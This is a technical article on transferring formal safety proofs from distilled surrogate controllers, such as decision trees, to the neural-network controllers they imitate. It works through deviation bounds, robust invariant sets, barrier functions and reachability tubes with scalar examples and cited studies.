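# Transferring a safety proof from a distilled controller to the neural network it imitates

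## The surrogate's proof and the gap to the network

A controller is a rule that reads the state of a physical system and returns the next input to apply, such as a motor torque or a braking force. Engineers increasingly obtain such rules by training neural networks, often with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. A high reward in tests does not guarantee that the system will never crash, and proving a large network safe can take too much computation. Engineers can instead train a simpler controller, such as a decision tree or a short program, to imitate the network, and prove that controller safe. The proof covers only the simpler controller, and whether it can be extended to the network depends on how much the two controllers differ and how much difference the proof allows.

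### Plants, closed loops and invariant sets

Control engineers call the controlled system the *plant*. In discrete time, the plant is a function f that gives the next state, x⁺ = f(x, u, w), from the current state x, the controller's output u and a *disturbance* w. The disturbance represents uncontrolled influences, such as gusts of wind. Its value is unknown but bounded, and a safety proof must hold for every value within the bound. Feeding the controller's output back into the plant gives the *closed loop*, in which the current state and the disturbance determine the next state.

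A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show how the pieces fit together:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

The *safe set* is the interval |x| ≤ 1. Without control (u = 0) or disturbance, the state grows by a fifth at every step. From 0.5 it moves to 0.6, 0.72, 0.86 and then 1.04, which is outside the safe set. The controller u = −0.7x more than cancels this growth, and the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + w.

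The *reachable set* at a given time is the set of all states the loop can be in at that time, given every allowed starting state and disturbance. Suppose the loop may start anywhere in [−1, 1]. After one step it is in [−0.6, 0.6], because 0.5 · 1 + 0.1 = 0.6. After two steps the interval is [−0.4, 0.4], after three [−0.3, 0.3], and it keeps shrinking towards [−0.2, 0.2]. These intervals are exact. For a nonlinear plant with several state variables, a verifier can usually compute only an over-approximation, a larger set of some convenient shape that is guaranteed to contain the true one. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calls a controller certified safe up to a time horizon if the over-approximated reachable set contains no unsafe state up to that horizon. A controller that fails this test may still be safe, since the unsafe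 states may lie only in the part that the over-approximation added.

Extending a safety proof from a finite horizon to all future time requires an *invariant set*, a set of states that the loop never leaves once it is inside. The set is *robust* if this holds under every allowed disturbance. For the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + w, the whole safe interval [−1, 1] is robust invariant, because one step takes every state in it to [−0.6, 0.6]. This one-step calculation proves that the loop stays safe forever if it starts in the interval. Kresse and colleagues use the same test in their software. Once all the states reachable at one step lie within those reachable at the step before, and no unsafe state has been found, the proof covers all future time. The interval [−0.2, 0.2] is also robust invariant, and it is the smallest such interval around zero.

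A safe set need not be invariant. With u = 0, for example, the state 0.9 is safe but its successor, 1.08, is not. Similarly, a car may be clear of an obstacle but already moving too fast to brake in time. A verifier therefore has to follow the loop over many steps and cannot just inspect the controller's output state by state.

### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a simple model on the outputs of a complex one. Here the complex model is the neural controller π, the *network*, whose safety is in question, and the simple one is the *surrogate* κ. In the example, κ(x) = −0.7x. The network π resembles −0.7x but has thousands of weights, so its formula is too long to reason about by hand.

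The best-known procedure, VIPER, produces decision trees (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, 2018). In the first round, the network controls the plant, and the program records the states it passes through and the network's action in each. In later rounds, the latest tree controls the plant, and the network supplies the action the tree should have returned in each state. Each round trains a new tree on all the data collected so far, with more weight on states where the worst action would lose a lot of reward. At the end, the program keeps the tree that performs best.

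A tree of this kind compares one state variable with a threshold at each inner node and returns an action at each leaf. This divides the state space into boxes, each with one fixed action (or one linear formula). To move a set of states forward by one step, a verifier splits the set along the edges of the boxes and applies the plant's equation to each piece, using the action for that box. A short program with a few if-branches has the same structure, and polynomial controllers suit algebraic solvers. For a network, the verifier must bound the values inside every layer over a whole region of inputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that even deciding whether a network can return an unsafe action somewhere in a given region is NP-hard, so the worst-case effort of exact methods grows exponentially with the network's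 size.

The advantage of trees is limited because neighbouring states can fall into different boxes and receive quite different actions, so the verifier must split its sets repeatedly. A tree with ℓ leaves can produce up to ℓ^k separate sets after k control steps.

How much easier trees are to verify in practice also depends on when the comparison was made. In 2018 Bastani and colleagues measured how far one can perturb a state of the video game Pong before the controller's action changes. For the tree, this took under 2.9 seconds per state. For the network, Reluplex, then a leading verifier, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. Network verifiers have since become much faster. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that treats the network, plant and safety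 condition as one function, bounds it over a region, and splits the region wherever the bound is inconclusive, processing tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. If such a tool can determine whether the network's own closed loop is safe, a surrogate is unnecessary. But the mature tools, according to Marzari and colleagues, are those for single decisions, and reasoning over many steps still takes a lot of computation, so the case for distillation is strongest for multi-step proofs.

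Another way to avoid the gap is to convert the network exactly. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes how to transform neural controllers into equivalent soft decision trees, so there is no difference between the two to bound. Ordinary distillation gives up that equivalence to get a smaller model.

### What the proofs have covered

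The standard test case is CartPole, in which a cart must keep a hinged pole upright by pushing left or right. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network into a decision tree, and three nodes were enough for full reward. They wrote the tree, the plant and the event "the pole tips too far" as one logical formula and gave it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 proved within 1.5 seconds that no such values exist. The proof covers the first 10 steps of an episode, starting states within 0.05 of zero in each of the four state variables, and a linear approximation of the plant. They also wanted to prove stability, the property that the system settles at its goal. Neither the distilled tree nor the network was stable, so they distilled a new tree from a classical controller, and their stability proof applies to that tree.

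Ten steps are few for a task whose episodes last 200 or more. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted 21 new trees with VIPER and verified them with a method that propagates boxes of states and over-approximates the true dynamics instead of linearising them. Three of these trees, chosen for their nearly maximal reward, pass the 10-step test, as do three tree policies trained by another method. None of the 21 VIPER trees is verified safe for 200 steps. Twenty of them fail before step 200 in actual episodes, so loose boxes are not the only reason. The other tree has neither a proof nor a known failure. One of the high-reward trees fails from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly one chance in eight thousand of including such a start.

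These trees are different from the 2018 ones, and the condition is stricter because König and colleagues also count it as a failure if the cart leaves its track. The old proof is still valid for the steps it covered, but it does not cover step 11.

Some trees can be verified over longer horizons. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, verified distilled trees for plants that move continuously between the controller's decisions. An analysis that checks only the decision times would miss a trajectory that crosses a safety limit and returns before the next decision. For a CartPole tree with five nodes, their method reached a point where no new states appeared, which proves that the pole stays within its angle limit forever. They also showed that over unbounded time the problem is undecidable, even when the plant's velocity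 equals the controller's output, so no algorithm can solve it for every tree and the search for a proof may never end. Over bounded time, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

All of these results are about surrogates. Schilling and colleagues state that imitation provides no guarantee of correctness and that the tree needs its own analysis. Likewise, a proof about the tree does not establish that the network is safe. Their largest example is a tree that steers a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, by imitating a neural network. Another group had already verified the network by splitting the starting states into 16 parts, which took between 10 and 59 minutes each. Verifying the tree took less than seven minutes without splitting the starting states, and neither proof used the other.

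A toy version of Pong in the VIPER paper shows the independence even more clearly. The extracted tree played perfectly in tests, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree to fix it, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. They say in a footnote about the network that they have "no way of knowing if other counterexamples exist for that controller".

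### Why high agreement is not enough

A surrogate can agree with the network almost everywhere without its safety proof carrying over to the network. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) report trees that return the same action as the drone-steering networks in 97.9 percent of held-out cases. They verify the trees, but for the networks they rely on 10,000 simulated episodes. They acknowledge that the framework verifies an abstraction and not the networks themselves, and they claim no provably conservative bound.

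An agreement rate is an average over some collection of states, but a controller's actions determine which states it visits next, so the average can mislead badly. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which the imitator that agrees more with the best controller earns less reward. A corridor of states runs left and right from the start. The best controller walks left and, just before the left end, turns down into a side room that holds the full reward T. One imitator walks left everywhere. It disagrees with the best controller in only one state, a rate of 1/T, but it misses the side room and earns nothing. Another imitator walks right everywhere and disagrees at nearly every step, yet it collects almost the full reward at the other end.

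The same thing can happen to safety in the one-dimensional example. If the loop starts in [−0.2, 0.2], it stays there under the surrogate, so anyone running the surrogate would compare the two controllers only at these states. Suppose a network returns exactly −0.7x in this interval, except between 0.19 and 0.2, where it returns 0.1. Outside the interval, where no comparison took place, it returns 0. With uniformly random disturbances, the surrogate's loop spends fewer than one step in a thousand between 0.19 and 0.2 in the long run, so the measured agreement exceeds 99.9 percent. But if the network takes control at x = 0.2, the next state is 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.34. The state then grows uncontrolled, and six steps later it is 1.015 and unsafe, again without any disturbance.

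The odd action at 0.2 did less damage than the state it led to. Marzari and colleagues describe this as the general difficulty with learned controllers, in that small errors shift the distribution of states and violations may appear only after long horizons. A better score does not solve this by itself. According to *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*, how to measure the quality of a distilled model against its original network is an open problem.

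### Three obligations

We can still extend a proof about the surrogate to the network if we replace the average with a worst case. This requires showing three things.

The surrogate's proof must leave a margin for the difference between the surrogate and the network. In the example, the surrogate takes every state in [−1, 1] to a state of magnitude at most 0.6, and the limit is 1, so the margin is 0.4. Some valid proofs have no margin. The surrogate u = −0.3x gives the loop x⁺ = 0.9x + w, which also keeps [−1, 1] invariant, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, but the slightest difference between network and surrogate at the edge of the interval could break the proof. The same is true of u = −0.7x if invariance is proved only for [−0.2, 0.2]. The *deviation budget* ε* is the largest difference between the controllers for which the surrogate's proof still holds, and a verifier that aims at transfer should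 look for a proof with a large budget.

Someone must also bound the *deviation*, e(x) = π(x) − κ(x), the difference between the two outputs at the same state. A *deviation bound* ε is a number that |e(x)| never exceeds at any state of a stated region. A mean error or the largest error in a sample does not qualify. Writing the network as κ(x) + e(x) turns its closed loop into

x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x) + w,

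so that the deviation enters the loop exactly where the disturbance does; the invariance theorem for such loops builds on this. A related argument exists for the case where engineers simplify the plant and keep the controller. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) bounds the one-step mismatch between a reduced model and the full system, derives a limit on the probability of a violation over a finite horizon, and suggests a stricter safety constraint on the reduced model to make up for the mismatch.

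Finally, the bound has to hold everywhere the network's own trajectories go. The network with the faulty sliver shows why this is a separate requirement. On [−0.2, 0.2], its deviation from the surrogate is at most 0.24, reached at x = 0.2, where the surrogate returns −0.14 and the network returns 0.1. This is well below the 0.4 margin on [−1, 1], but the network still fails because its trajectory leaves [−0.2, 0.2]. Outside that interval, the deviation is 0.7x, which exceeds 0.4 once x is above about 0.57.

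The bound must hold wherever the network takes the system, but where the system goes depends on the deviation itself. Proving the bound on an entire invariant set, one that the system cannot leave under any deviation within the bound, resolves this apparent circularity. If |e(x)| ≤ 0.4 at every state in [−1, 1], then a system that starts in [−1, 1] under the network's control is still there after one step, so the same bound applies at the next step and at every later one. No amount of data from the surrogate's trajectories can establish the bound on the whole set, and neither can data from the network's own test runs, which cover only the starting states and disturbances that were tried.

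## Robust invariant sets with the deviation counted as a disturbance

### The invariance theorem

Let S be a set of states inside the safe set, and let ε be a number that satisfies two conditions:

1. If x is in S, then f(x, κ(x) + e, w) is also in S, for every e with |e| ≤ ε and every allowed disturbance w.
2. |π(x) − κ(x)| ≤ ε for every x in S.

Then S is robust invariant under the network, so a plant that starts in S is always safe.

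The proof is by induction over the time steps. Suppose the state x_k is in S. By condition 2, the deviation e_k = π(x_k) − κ(x_k) has size at most ε. The network's output is κ(x_k) + e_k, so the next state is f(x_k, κ(x_k) + e_k, w_k), which is in S by condition 1. As in the earlier argument for [−1, 1], the proof uses the deviation bound only at states already known to be in S.

Conditions 1 and 2 of the theorem can be checked separately. Condition 1 concerns the plant and the surrogate, so a verifier can check it without loading the network. Condition 2 involves the network but no dynamics. It compares two functions at single states, and mature network verifiers are best at checking single decisions. The proof makes no assumption about how the deviation behaves, so the deviation may jump, depend on the state or always push in the same direction. For a decision tree, the verifier checks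 condition 1 by replacing the action a at each leaf with the interval [a − ε, a + ε] and propagating sets as before.

In the scalar example with S = [−1, 1], the worst case is x = 1 with e and w both at their upper limits, so condition 1 becomes

0.5 + 0.1 + ε ≤ 1,

and the deviation budget ε* equals the margin of 0.4 found earlier.

A network can fail the test and still be safe. The network π(x) = −1.2x deviates from the surrogate by 0.5|x|, which reaches 0.5 at the edge of S and exceeds the budget. But its loop is x⁺ = w, so the state stays within [−0.1, 0.1] after the first step. The network fails because Condition 1 allows for a deviation in the most harmful direction at every state, while this network's deviation always pushes the state towards zero.

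### From an input error to a state disturbance

In the example, the deviation is added to the state just as w is, because the input has coefficient 1. In general, the input passes through f first, whereas many methods of robust control expect a disturbance added to the next state. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, convert one into the other with the plant's Lipschitz constant in the input, L_u, which is a number such that

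|f(x, u + e, w) − f(x, u, w)| ≤ L_u·|e|.

A deviation of at most ε then acts like a state disturbance of size at most L_u·ε. In their main example, a simulated chemical reactor, L_u is 0.05 and ε is 0.05, so the deviation contributes at most 0.0025. The reactor's own disturbance is at most 0.001, so the controller must tolerate a total disturbance of up to 0.0035.

This conversion discards the direction of the error. A second example by Alsmeier and colleagues is a drone that moves vertically, with its altitude and velocity as the state. Over one time step, a thrust error of 3 newtons changes the velocity by 0.15 metres per second and leaves the next altitude unchanged. After conversion, the disturbance can be any vector of length up to 0.15, including a jump in altitude that no thrust error could produce. L_u must also be large enough for the state in which the input has the most effect,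 so it overstates the effect everywhere else.

If the input enters linearly, as in x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, this loss is avoidable. The *Minkowski sum* P ⊕ Q of two sets is the set of all sums of an element of P and an element of Q. If W is the set of allowed disturbances and E the set of all deviations of size at most ε, the inflated disturbance set is exactly W ⊕ BE. In the example, it is [−0.1, 0.1] ⊕ [−ε, ε] = [−0.1 − ε, 0.1 + ε]. For the drone, BE is a line segment along the velocity axis instead of a disc. However, *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains that a Minkowski sum of polytopes has more corners than the polytopes themselves, so a verifier that adds a disturbance set at every step may end up with a description too large to handle.

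### The largest and the smallest invariant set

The theorem requires a set S but does not provide one. To find the largest, a verifier starts with the whole safe set S₀ and repeatedly deletes the states that the loop could leave:

S_{i+1} = {x in S_i : f(x, κ(x) + e, w) is in S_i for all |e| ≤ ε and all allowed w}.

If a round deletes nothing, the remaining set is the largest invariant set within the safe set. In the example, when ε ≤ 0.4, the first round deletes nothing, so all of [−1, 1] is invariant. When ε = 0.45, the inflated disturbance has size 0.55, and a state survives the first round only if 0.5|x| + 0.55 ≤ 1, that is, if |x| ≤ 0.9. The next rounds leave |x| ≤ 0.7, then |x| ≤ 0.3, and then nothing, so the safe set contains no invariant set for this deviation bound.

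Stopping early would be a mistake, because the resulting set may not be invariant. For example, the interval [−0.7, 0.7] is not invariant, since from 0.7 the loop can reach 0.35 + 0.55 = 0.9. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) makes the same point about a related problem, where the controller has not yet been chosen. There, the intermediate sets approximate the largest invariant set from outside as closely as desired, but they are generally not invariant. The paper also offers a method that approximates the set from inside, as a safety proof requires.

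The guarantee can also end abruptly. In the example, the whole safe interval is invariant at ε = 0.4, but no part of it is at any larger value. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) studies this threshold for linear plants by scaling the disturbance set and asking when the shrinking sets become empty. With several state variables the threshold is hard to calculate, because each round combines Minkowski sums and differences with intersections and preimages.

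The smallest invariant set contains the states that the loop can reach from zero. Write v = 0.1 + ε for the size of the inflated disturbance. After one step from zero the state can be as large as v, after two steps v + 0.5v, and after many steps it approaches

v·(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2v = 2(0.1 + ε).

For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax + v with v in a set V, the smallest invariant set is the infinite Minkowski sum V ⊕ AV ⊕ A²V ⊕ …, which a computer can rarely evaluate exactly. *Invariant Approximations of the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set* (Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues, 2005) gives the standard remedy, which is to stop after s terms, once AˢV fits inside a scaled-down copy αV with α < 1, and enlarge the partial sum by the factor 1/(1 − α). The result is invariant and contains the smallest invariant set. In the example, one term is enough, and α = 0.5 gives a factor of 2 and the exact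 answer, 2v. *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (Trodden, 2015) fixes the directions of the set's faces in advance and finds the smallest invariant set with those face directions by solving a single linear program.

The smallest invariant set gives a second way to calculate the budget. A linear loop has an invariant set within its constraints if and only if the smallest one fits inside them, a known result that *Computation of Input Disturbance Sets for Constrained Output Reachability* (2021) builds on. In the example, this means 2(0.1 + ε) ≤ 1, which again gives ε ≤ 0.4. The same paper searches for a disturbance set that produces a prescribed set of outputs. For a plant with several inputs, an engineer could use this approach to express the budget as a set that allows, for example, a larger error in steering than in braking.

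The theorem works with any invariant set S between the smallest and the largest, and the choice affects both conditions. If ε = 0.1, S can be any interval [−r, r] with r between 0.4 and 1. A smaller S covers fewer starting states, but the network has to stay close to the surrogate on a smaller region. The deviation allowed there, 0.5r − 0.1, is also smaller. The faulty network of the previous section shows that the two conditions can conflict. On [−0.2, 0.2] it deviates by up to 0.24, which requires r ≥ 0.68. At x = 0.68 its deviation is 0.476, which requires r ≥ 1.15, outside the safe set. No interval satisfies both conditions, so the theorem rightly gives no guarantee.

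### Actuator limits

Motors and valves have limits, and κ(x) + e can exceed them even if κ(x) does not. If exceeding a limit is a violation, the surrogate must leave a margin. Alsmeier and colleagues leave this margin by shrinking the set of allowed inputs by ε, so their verified controller may choose an input u only if u + e is allowed whenever |e| ≤ ε. In the reactor, the input is the concentration of a chemical in the feed, which must lie between 1.00 and 1.50 moles per litre. With ε = 0.05, the verified controller may use only values from 1.05 to 1.45.

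In the scalar example, suppose the actuator allows |u| ≤ 0.8. The surrogate's largest output on [−1, 1] is 0.7, which leaves 0.1 for the deviation, so the actuator, rather than the state, now determines the budget.

Many actuators deliver their maximum when a command exceeds it. For these, the engineer can include the clipping in the plant's function f, and the theorem applies unchanged. The example's budget is then 0.4 again, because the dangerous deviation at x = 1 weakens the correction from −0.7 to −0.3, which is further from the limit. Clipping affects only commands that push the state back too strongly.

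### The barrier-function version

For plants that move continuously in time, a *barrier function* is often easier to work with than a computed set. It is a smooth function h(x) that is positive inside S, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Suppose the plant is

dx/dt = f₀(x) + g(x)u.

If h can never become negative along a trajectory, S is invariant. To prove this, a verifier shows that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

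where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside S, where h is large, this lets h fall quickly, but on the boundary h may not fall at all.

The surrogate usually satisfies the inequality with something to spare, and the spare amount is its slack,

m(x) = ∇h(x)·(f₀(x) + g(x)κ(x)) + α(h(x)).

Switching to the network changes dh/dt by ∇h(x)·g(x)e(x), which in the worst case is −|∇h(x)·g(x)|·ε. The inequality therefore holds for the network as well if

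m(x) ≥ |∇h(x)·g(x)|·ε for every x in S.

If the plant has its own disturbance, the worst-case effect of that disturbance must be subtracted from the slack. *Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions in the Presence of Disturbances* (Yaghoubi, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2020) calculates this worst case at each state by solving a linear program. Unlike the Lipschitz conversion, the barrier inequality takes the direction of the error into account, because ∇h(x)·g(x) measures only how far the input can push the state towards the boundary.

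*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) gives a small example that shows why the slack must be compared with this factor. The plant is dx/dt = −x + x²u, and the safe set is x ≤ 2. The controller u = 0 is safe, since a positive x then decays towards zero. With h = 2 − x and α(h) = h, its slack is 2 at every state. But |∇h·g| is x², which equals 4 on the boundary, so the budget is 2/4 = 0.5. When Kolathaya and Ames add a constant input error of 1, twice that budget, the state grows from 2 without bound.

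Their remedy is to add the term ∇h·g to the controller, here −x², so that the controller pushes back hardest where an input error has the most effect. On the boundary, the plant then tolerates errors up to 4.5. Kolathaya and Ames prove a general result for this kind of controller. They call a set S *input-to-state safe* if, for every sufficiently small input error d, the slightly larger set

{x : h(x) + γ(|d|) ≥ 0}

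is invariant, where γ is increasing and γ(0) = 0. In their example γ(|d|) = d²/4, so an error of 1 can at most enlarge the set to x ≤ 2.25.

Under input-to-state safety, the guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the deviation grows, instead of failing abruptly. In the scalar example, ε = 0.45 leaves no invariant set within [−1, 1], but [−1.1, 1.1] is invariant, since 0.55 + 0.1 + 0.45 = 1.1. The larger set helps only if states with magnitudes between 1 and 1.1 are tolerable, or if the engineer included that much margin when defining the original set. The deviation bound must also hold on the larger set.

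The added term can require large inputs, for example −4 at x = 2 in the plant of Kolathaya and Ames. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) extends the theory to plants with limited inputs. When the surrogate is distilled from a given network, adding the term increases the surrogate's slack but also moves it away from the network, so the deviation may grow by as much as the budget.

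### Imitating a robust expert

*End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) uses input-to-state safety to transfer a guarantee to a neural network that steers from camera images. The network learns to imitate an existing verified controller, the expert, which has access to the true state. At each moment, the expert applies the input closest to that of an ordinary controller, subject to a barrier inequality with three extra margins. The most important margin is φ·|∇h·g|², where φ is a number the designer chooses.

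Their theorem makes three assumptions about the network:

- Every point on the boundary of the safe set has a training state within distance r₁.
- At the training states, the network's output differs from the expert's by at most M.
- In a band of width r₂ around the boundary, the network's output, as a function of the true state, has Lipschitz constant L.

If the expert's margins are large enough, the network keeps the plant inside the enlarged set

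{x : h(x) ≥ α⁻¹(−(L(r₁ + r₂) + M)² / 2φ)}.

The proof compares the network at an arbitrary state in the band with the expert at a nearby training state. The two states are at most r₁ + r₂ apart, so the two outputs differ by at most D = L(r₁ + r₂) + M. Two of the expert's margins cover the change in the barrier terms between the two states. The remaining term is φy² − Dy, where y = |∇h·g|, and it is never below −D²/(4φ). The theorem's bound of −D²/(2φ) is therefore conservative. Denser data, a closer fit and a larger φ each bring the enlarged set nearer to the original one.

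A continuous trajectory cannot leave the safe set without crossing its boundary, so the training states need to cover only the boundary. In discrete time, the state can jump from the interior to outside the set in one step, so the bound in the invariance theorem must hold on all of S. In the scalar example, a single deviation of 1 at x = 0 can take the state to 1.1 in one step.

Cosner and colleagues tested the method in simulation with an image network of about 3.4 million parameters. The network kept an inverted pendulum within 45 degrees of upright using an image and the angular velocity, and drove a car around a track using only the driver's view. They ran the pendulum for one second and the car for three, starting each from a grid of safe states. The barrier function never fell below 0.028 for the pendulum or 0.030 for the car, so every run stayed inside the original safe set, even where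 the network's path clearly differed from the expert's.

These runs support the idea of a robust expert, but they are not applications of the theorem. For the car, Cosner and colleagues write that their margins are probably much smaller than a proof needs, because the Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate. For the pendulum, they scaled two of the margins by r₁ = 0.01, although the theorem requires the larger r₁ + r₂. A few seconds of driving also cannot guarantee safety over unlimited time.

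### Designing the margin first, or taking what is left

Cosner and colleagues could choose how robust their expert would be before training a network. Engineers follow the same order in approximate model predictive control. A *model predictive controller* solves an optimisation problem at every time step to plan inputs over a fixed number of future steps, applies the first input and then plans again. This can be too slow for cheap hardware, so engineers train a network to reproduce the controller's outputs. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) already fixed the permitted input error before training the network.

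Alsmeier and colleagues follow the same plan for the reactor. They set ε to 0.05, a tenth of the input range, and design a predictive controller that tolerates an error of this size as well as the reactor's own disturbance. They prove that the set of states from which the controller's optimisation problem has a solution is robust invariant, so it can serve as S in the invariance theorem. They train the network after completing this proof. In 100 simulated runs, the largest difference between the network and the controller was less than 0.0009, far below the permitted 0.05. These runs are only a sample, and the proof relies on a separate bound. The network was also about 35 times faster than the controller. If a trained network's error exceeds ε, the engineer can train it again or redesign the controller with a larger ε.

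A larger ε forces the verified controller to keep its planned states farther from the limits. For the drone, Alsmeier and colleagues allow a thrust error of 3 newtons and plan 30 steps ahead. The error's possible effect grows over the plan, so by the last steps the planned state must stay about 9.4 units away from every limit. This removes 31 percent of the altitude range and 37 percent of the velocity range.

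Distillation for verification reverses the order, because the network already exists and nobody designed it to stay close to a robust controller. The surrogate has whatever margin the distillation leaves. VIPER, for instance, keeps the tree that earns the most reward, and that tree may have no margin. The engineer can choose another set S or distil again, but the network's behaviour is fixed.

In the scalar example, distilling a surrogate that is more robust than the network itself does not help, because the extra robustness at most offsets the surrogate's extra distance from the network. The surrogate u = −1.2x cancels the state completely and has a budget of 0.9 on [−1, 1], more than twice that of u = −0.7x. But if the network differs from −0.7x by at most ε₀, it may differ from −1.2x by as much as 0.5 + ε₀. The condition 0.5 + ε₀ ≤ 0.9 then gives ε₀ ≤ 0.4, the same limit as for u = −0.7x.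 Every surrogate u = −kx with k between 0.7 and 1.2 gives this limit, and values of k outside that range give a lower one.

Even methods that verify the network directly can contain a surrogate of this kind. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, search for invariant boxes and use an existing network verifier to enclose the network's output between two parallel linear functions on each box. The linear function halfway between them acts as the surrogate, and half the gap is the deviation bound. They use linear functions because constant bounds on the output would lose the connection between state and input. For example, the output of the network −0.7x on [−1, 1] lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Using only these constant bounds, the largest possible next state is 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 2. Using the linear function, it is 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.1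 = 0.6.

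## Tubes, shrunken safe regions and inflated reachable sets

The invariance theorem requires a set that the loop never leaves, and such a set may not exist. In the scalar example, no set within [−1, 1] is invariant when the deviation bound is ε = 0.45. A loop that starts at zero is still safe for three steps, because the state's magnitude is at most 0.55 after the first step, 0.825 after the second and 0.9625 after the third. To prove safety over a limited time, a verifier has to track the deviation's effect at each step. It can either bound the distance between the network's trajectory and the surrogate's, then check that the surrogate stays at least that far from every unsafe state, or add the deviation to the surrogate's output each time it computes the next reachable set.

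### The distance between the trajectories

Suppose the plant runs twice from the same starting state and with the same disturbances, once under the network and once under the surrogate. Call the states x_k and z_k. At x_k, the network's output differs from the surrogate's by at most ε, which changes the next state by at most L_u·ε, where L_u is again the plant's Lipschitz constant in the input. If the surrogate controlled the plant from both x_k and z_k, the next states would be at most L·|x_k − z_k| apart, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the surrogate's closed loop. Adding the two effects gives

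|x_{k+1} − z_{k+1}| ≤ L·|x_k − z_k| + L_u·ε.

The distance is zero at the start, so after k steps it is at most

r_k = L_u·ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^{k−1}) = L_u·ε·(L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or k·L_u·ε if L = 1. The *tube* consists of all states within r_k of a surrogate trajectory at step k.

The deviation bound has to hold at the network's states x_k, which nobody knows in advance. Induction solves this, as it does for invariant sets. If x_k is in the tube and |e(x)| ≤ ε at every state in the tube, then x_{k+1} is also in the tube by the inequality. A proof over ten steps therefore needs the bound only on the surrogate's first ten reachable sets, each enlarged by its r_k.

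The result depends heavily on the growth factor L. In the scalar example L_u is 1, and with ε = 0.01 three ways of choosing the factor give very different tubes:

| What the calculation uses | Growth factor | Radius after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate's closed loop | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| A fixed sequence of planned inputs | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Separate Lipschitz constants, added | 1.9 | 6.8 |

A verifier gets the factor 1.9 if it uses only the plant's Lipschitz constants, 1.2 in the state and 1 in the input, and the surrogate's, 0.7. It must then allow for the worst case, 1.2 + 1 · 0.7. The surrogate's output opposes the growth of the state, but the verifier can't use this because a Lipschitz constant bounds only the size of a change, not its direction. By step 8 the resulting tube has a radius of almost 1.9, so the bound is useless because the tube is larger than the safe set.

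The factor 1.2 is appropriate for a model predictive controller, which plans several inputs ahead. If an error displaces the next state, the rest of the old plan must still be usable from there. The planned inputs do not react to the displacement, so it grows by the plant's own factor of 1.2 at every step. For a distilled surrogate, this factor is larger than necessary. The deviation is the difference between the two controllers' outputs at the same state, so the network's output at x_k is within 0.01 of the surrogate's correction, −0.7x_k. The network therefore provides the surrogate's feedback to within that error, and the factor 0.5 applies.

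In continuous time, the same argument bounds the rate at which the distance grows. If r(t) is the solution of dr/dt = L·r + L_u·ε with r(0) = 0, a standard result called Grönwall's inequality shows that the distance never exceeds

r(t) = (L_u·ε/L)(e^{Lt} − 1).

For short times this is about L_u·ε·t, but later it grows exponentially. With L_u = L = 1 and ε = 0.01, it reaches 220 at t = 10.

### Contraction

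If L is below 1 in discrete time, the loop is *contracting*, which means the distance between two trajectories with the same disturbances shrinks by at least the factor L at every step. The sum 1 + L + L² + … then converges to 1/(1 − L), so the tube's radius never exceeds L_u·ε/(1 − L). In the scalar example this bound is 2ε, so for ε = 0.01 the radius is at most 0.02 at every step.

Continuous time needs a different constant. The loop dx/dt = −x has Lipschitz constant 1, so Grönwall's inequality gives an exponentially growing tube, although all trajectories of this loop converge. A one-sided constant keeps the sign. If F is the right-hand side of the surrogate's closed loop and

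(x − z)·(F(x) − F(z)) ≤ −c·|x − z|²

for some c > 0, then the distance grows at a rate of at most −c·|x − z| + L_u·ε, and the tube's radius is at most (L_u·ε/c)(1 − e^{−ct}). For dx/dt = −x with L_u = 1 and ε = 0.01, the radius stays below 0.01, whereas Grönwall's inequality gives 220 at t = 10.

Whether a loop contracts also depends on how one measures distance. Take the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + y, y⁺ = 0.5y. In Euclidean distance its Lipschitz constant is about 1.21, because a difference in y adds an equal difference to x one step later, while half of it remains in y. If one instead measures the size of a state as the larger of |x| and 4|y|, the constant is 0.75 and the loop contracts. The engineer must then measure the effect of the deviation in the same way, and convert the tube back into the original coordinates before comparing it with the safety limits.

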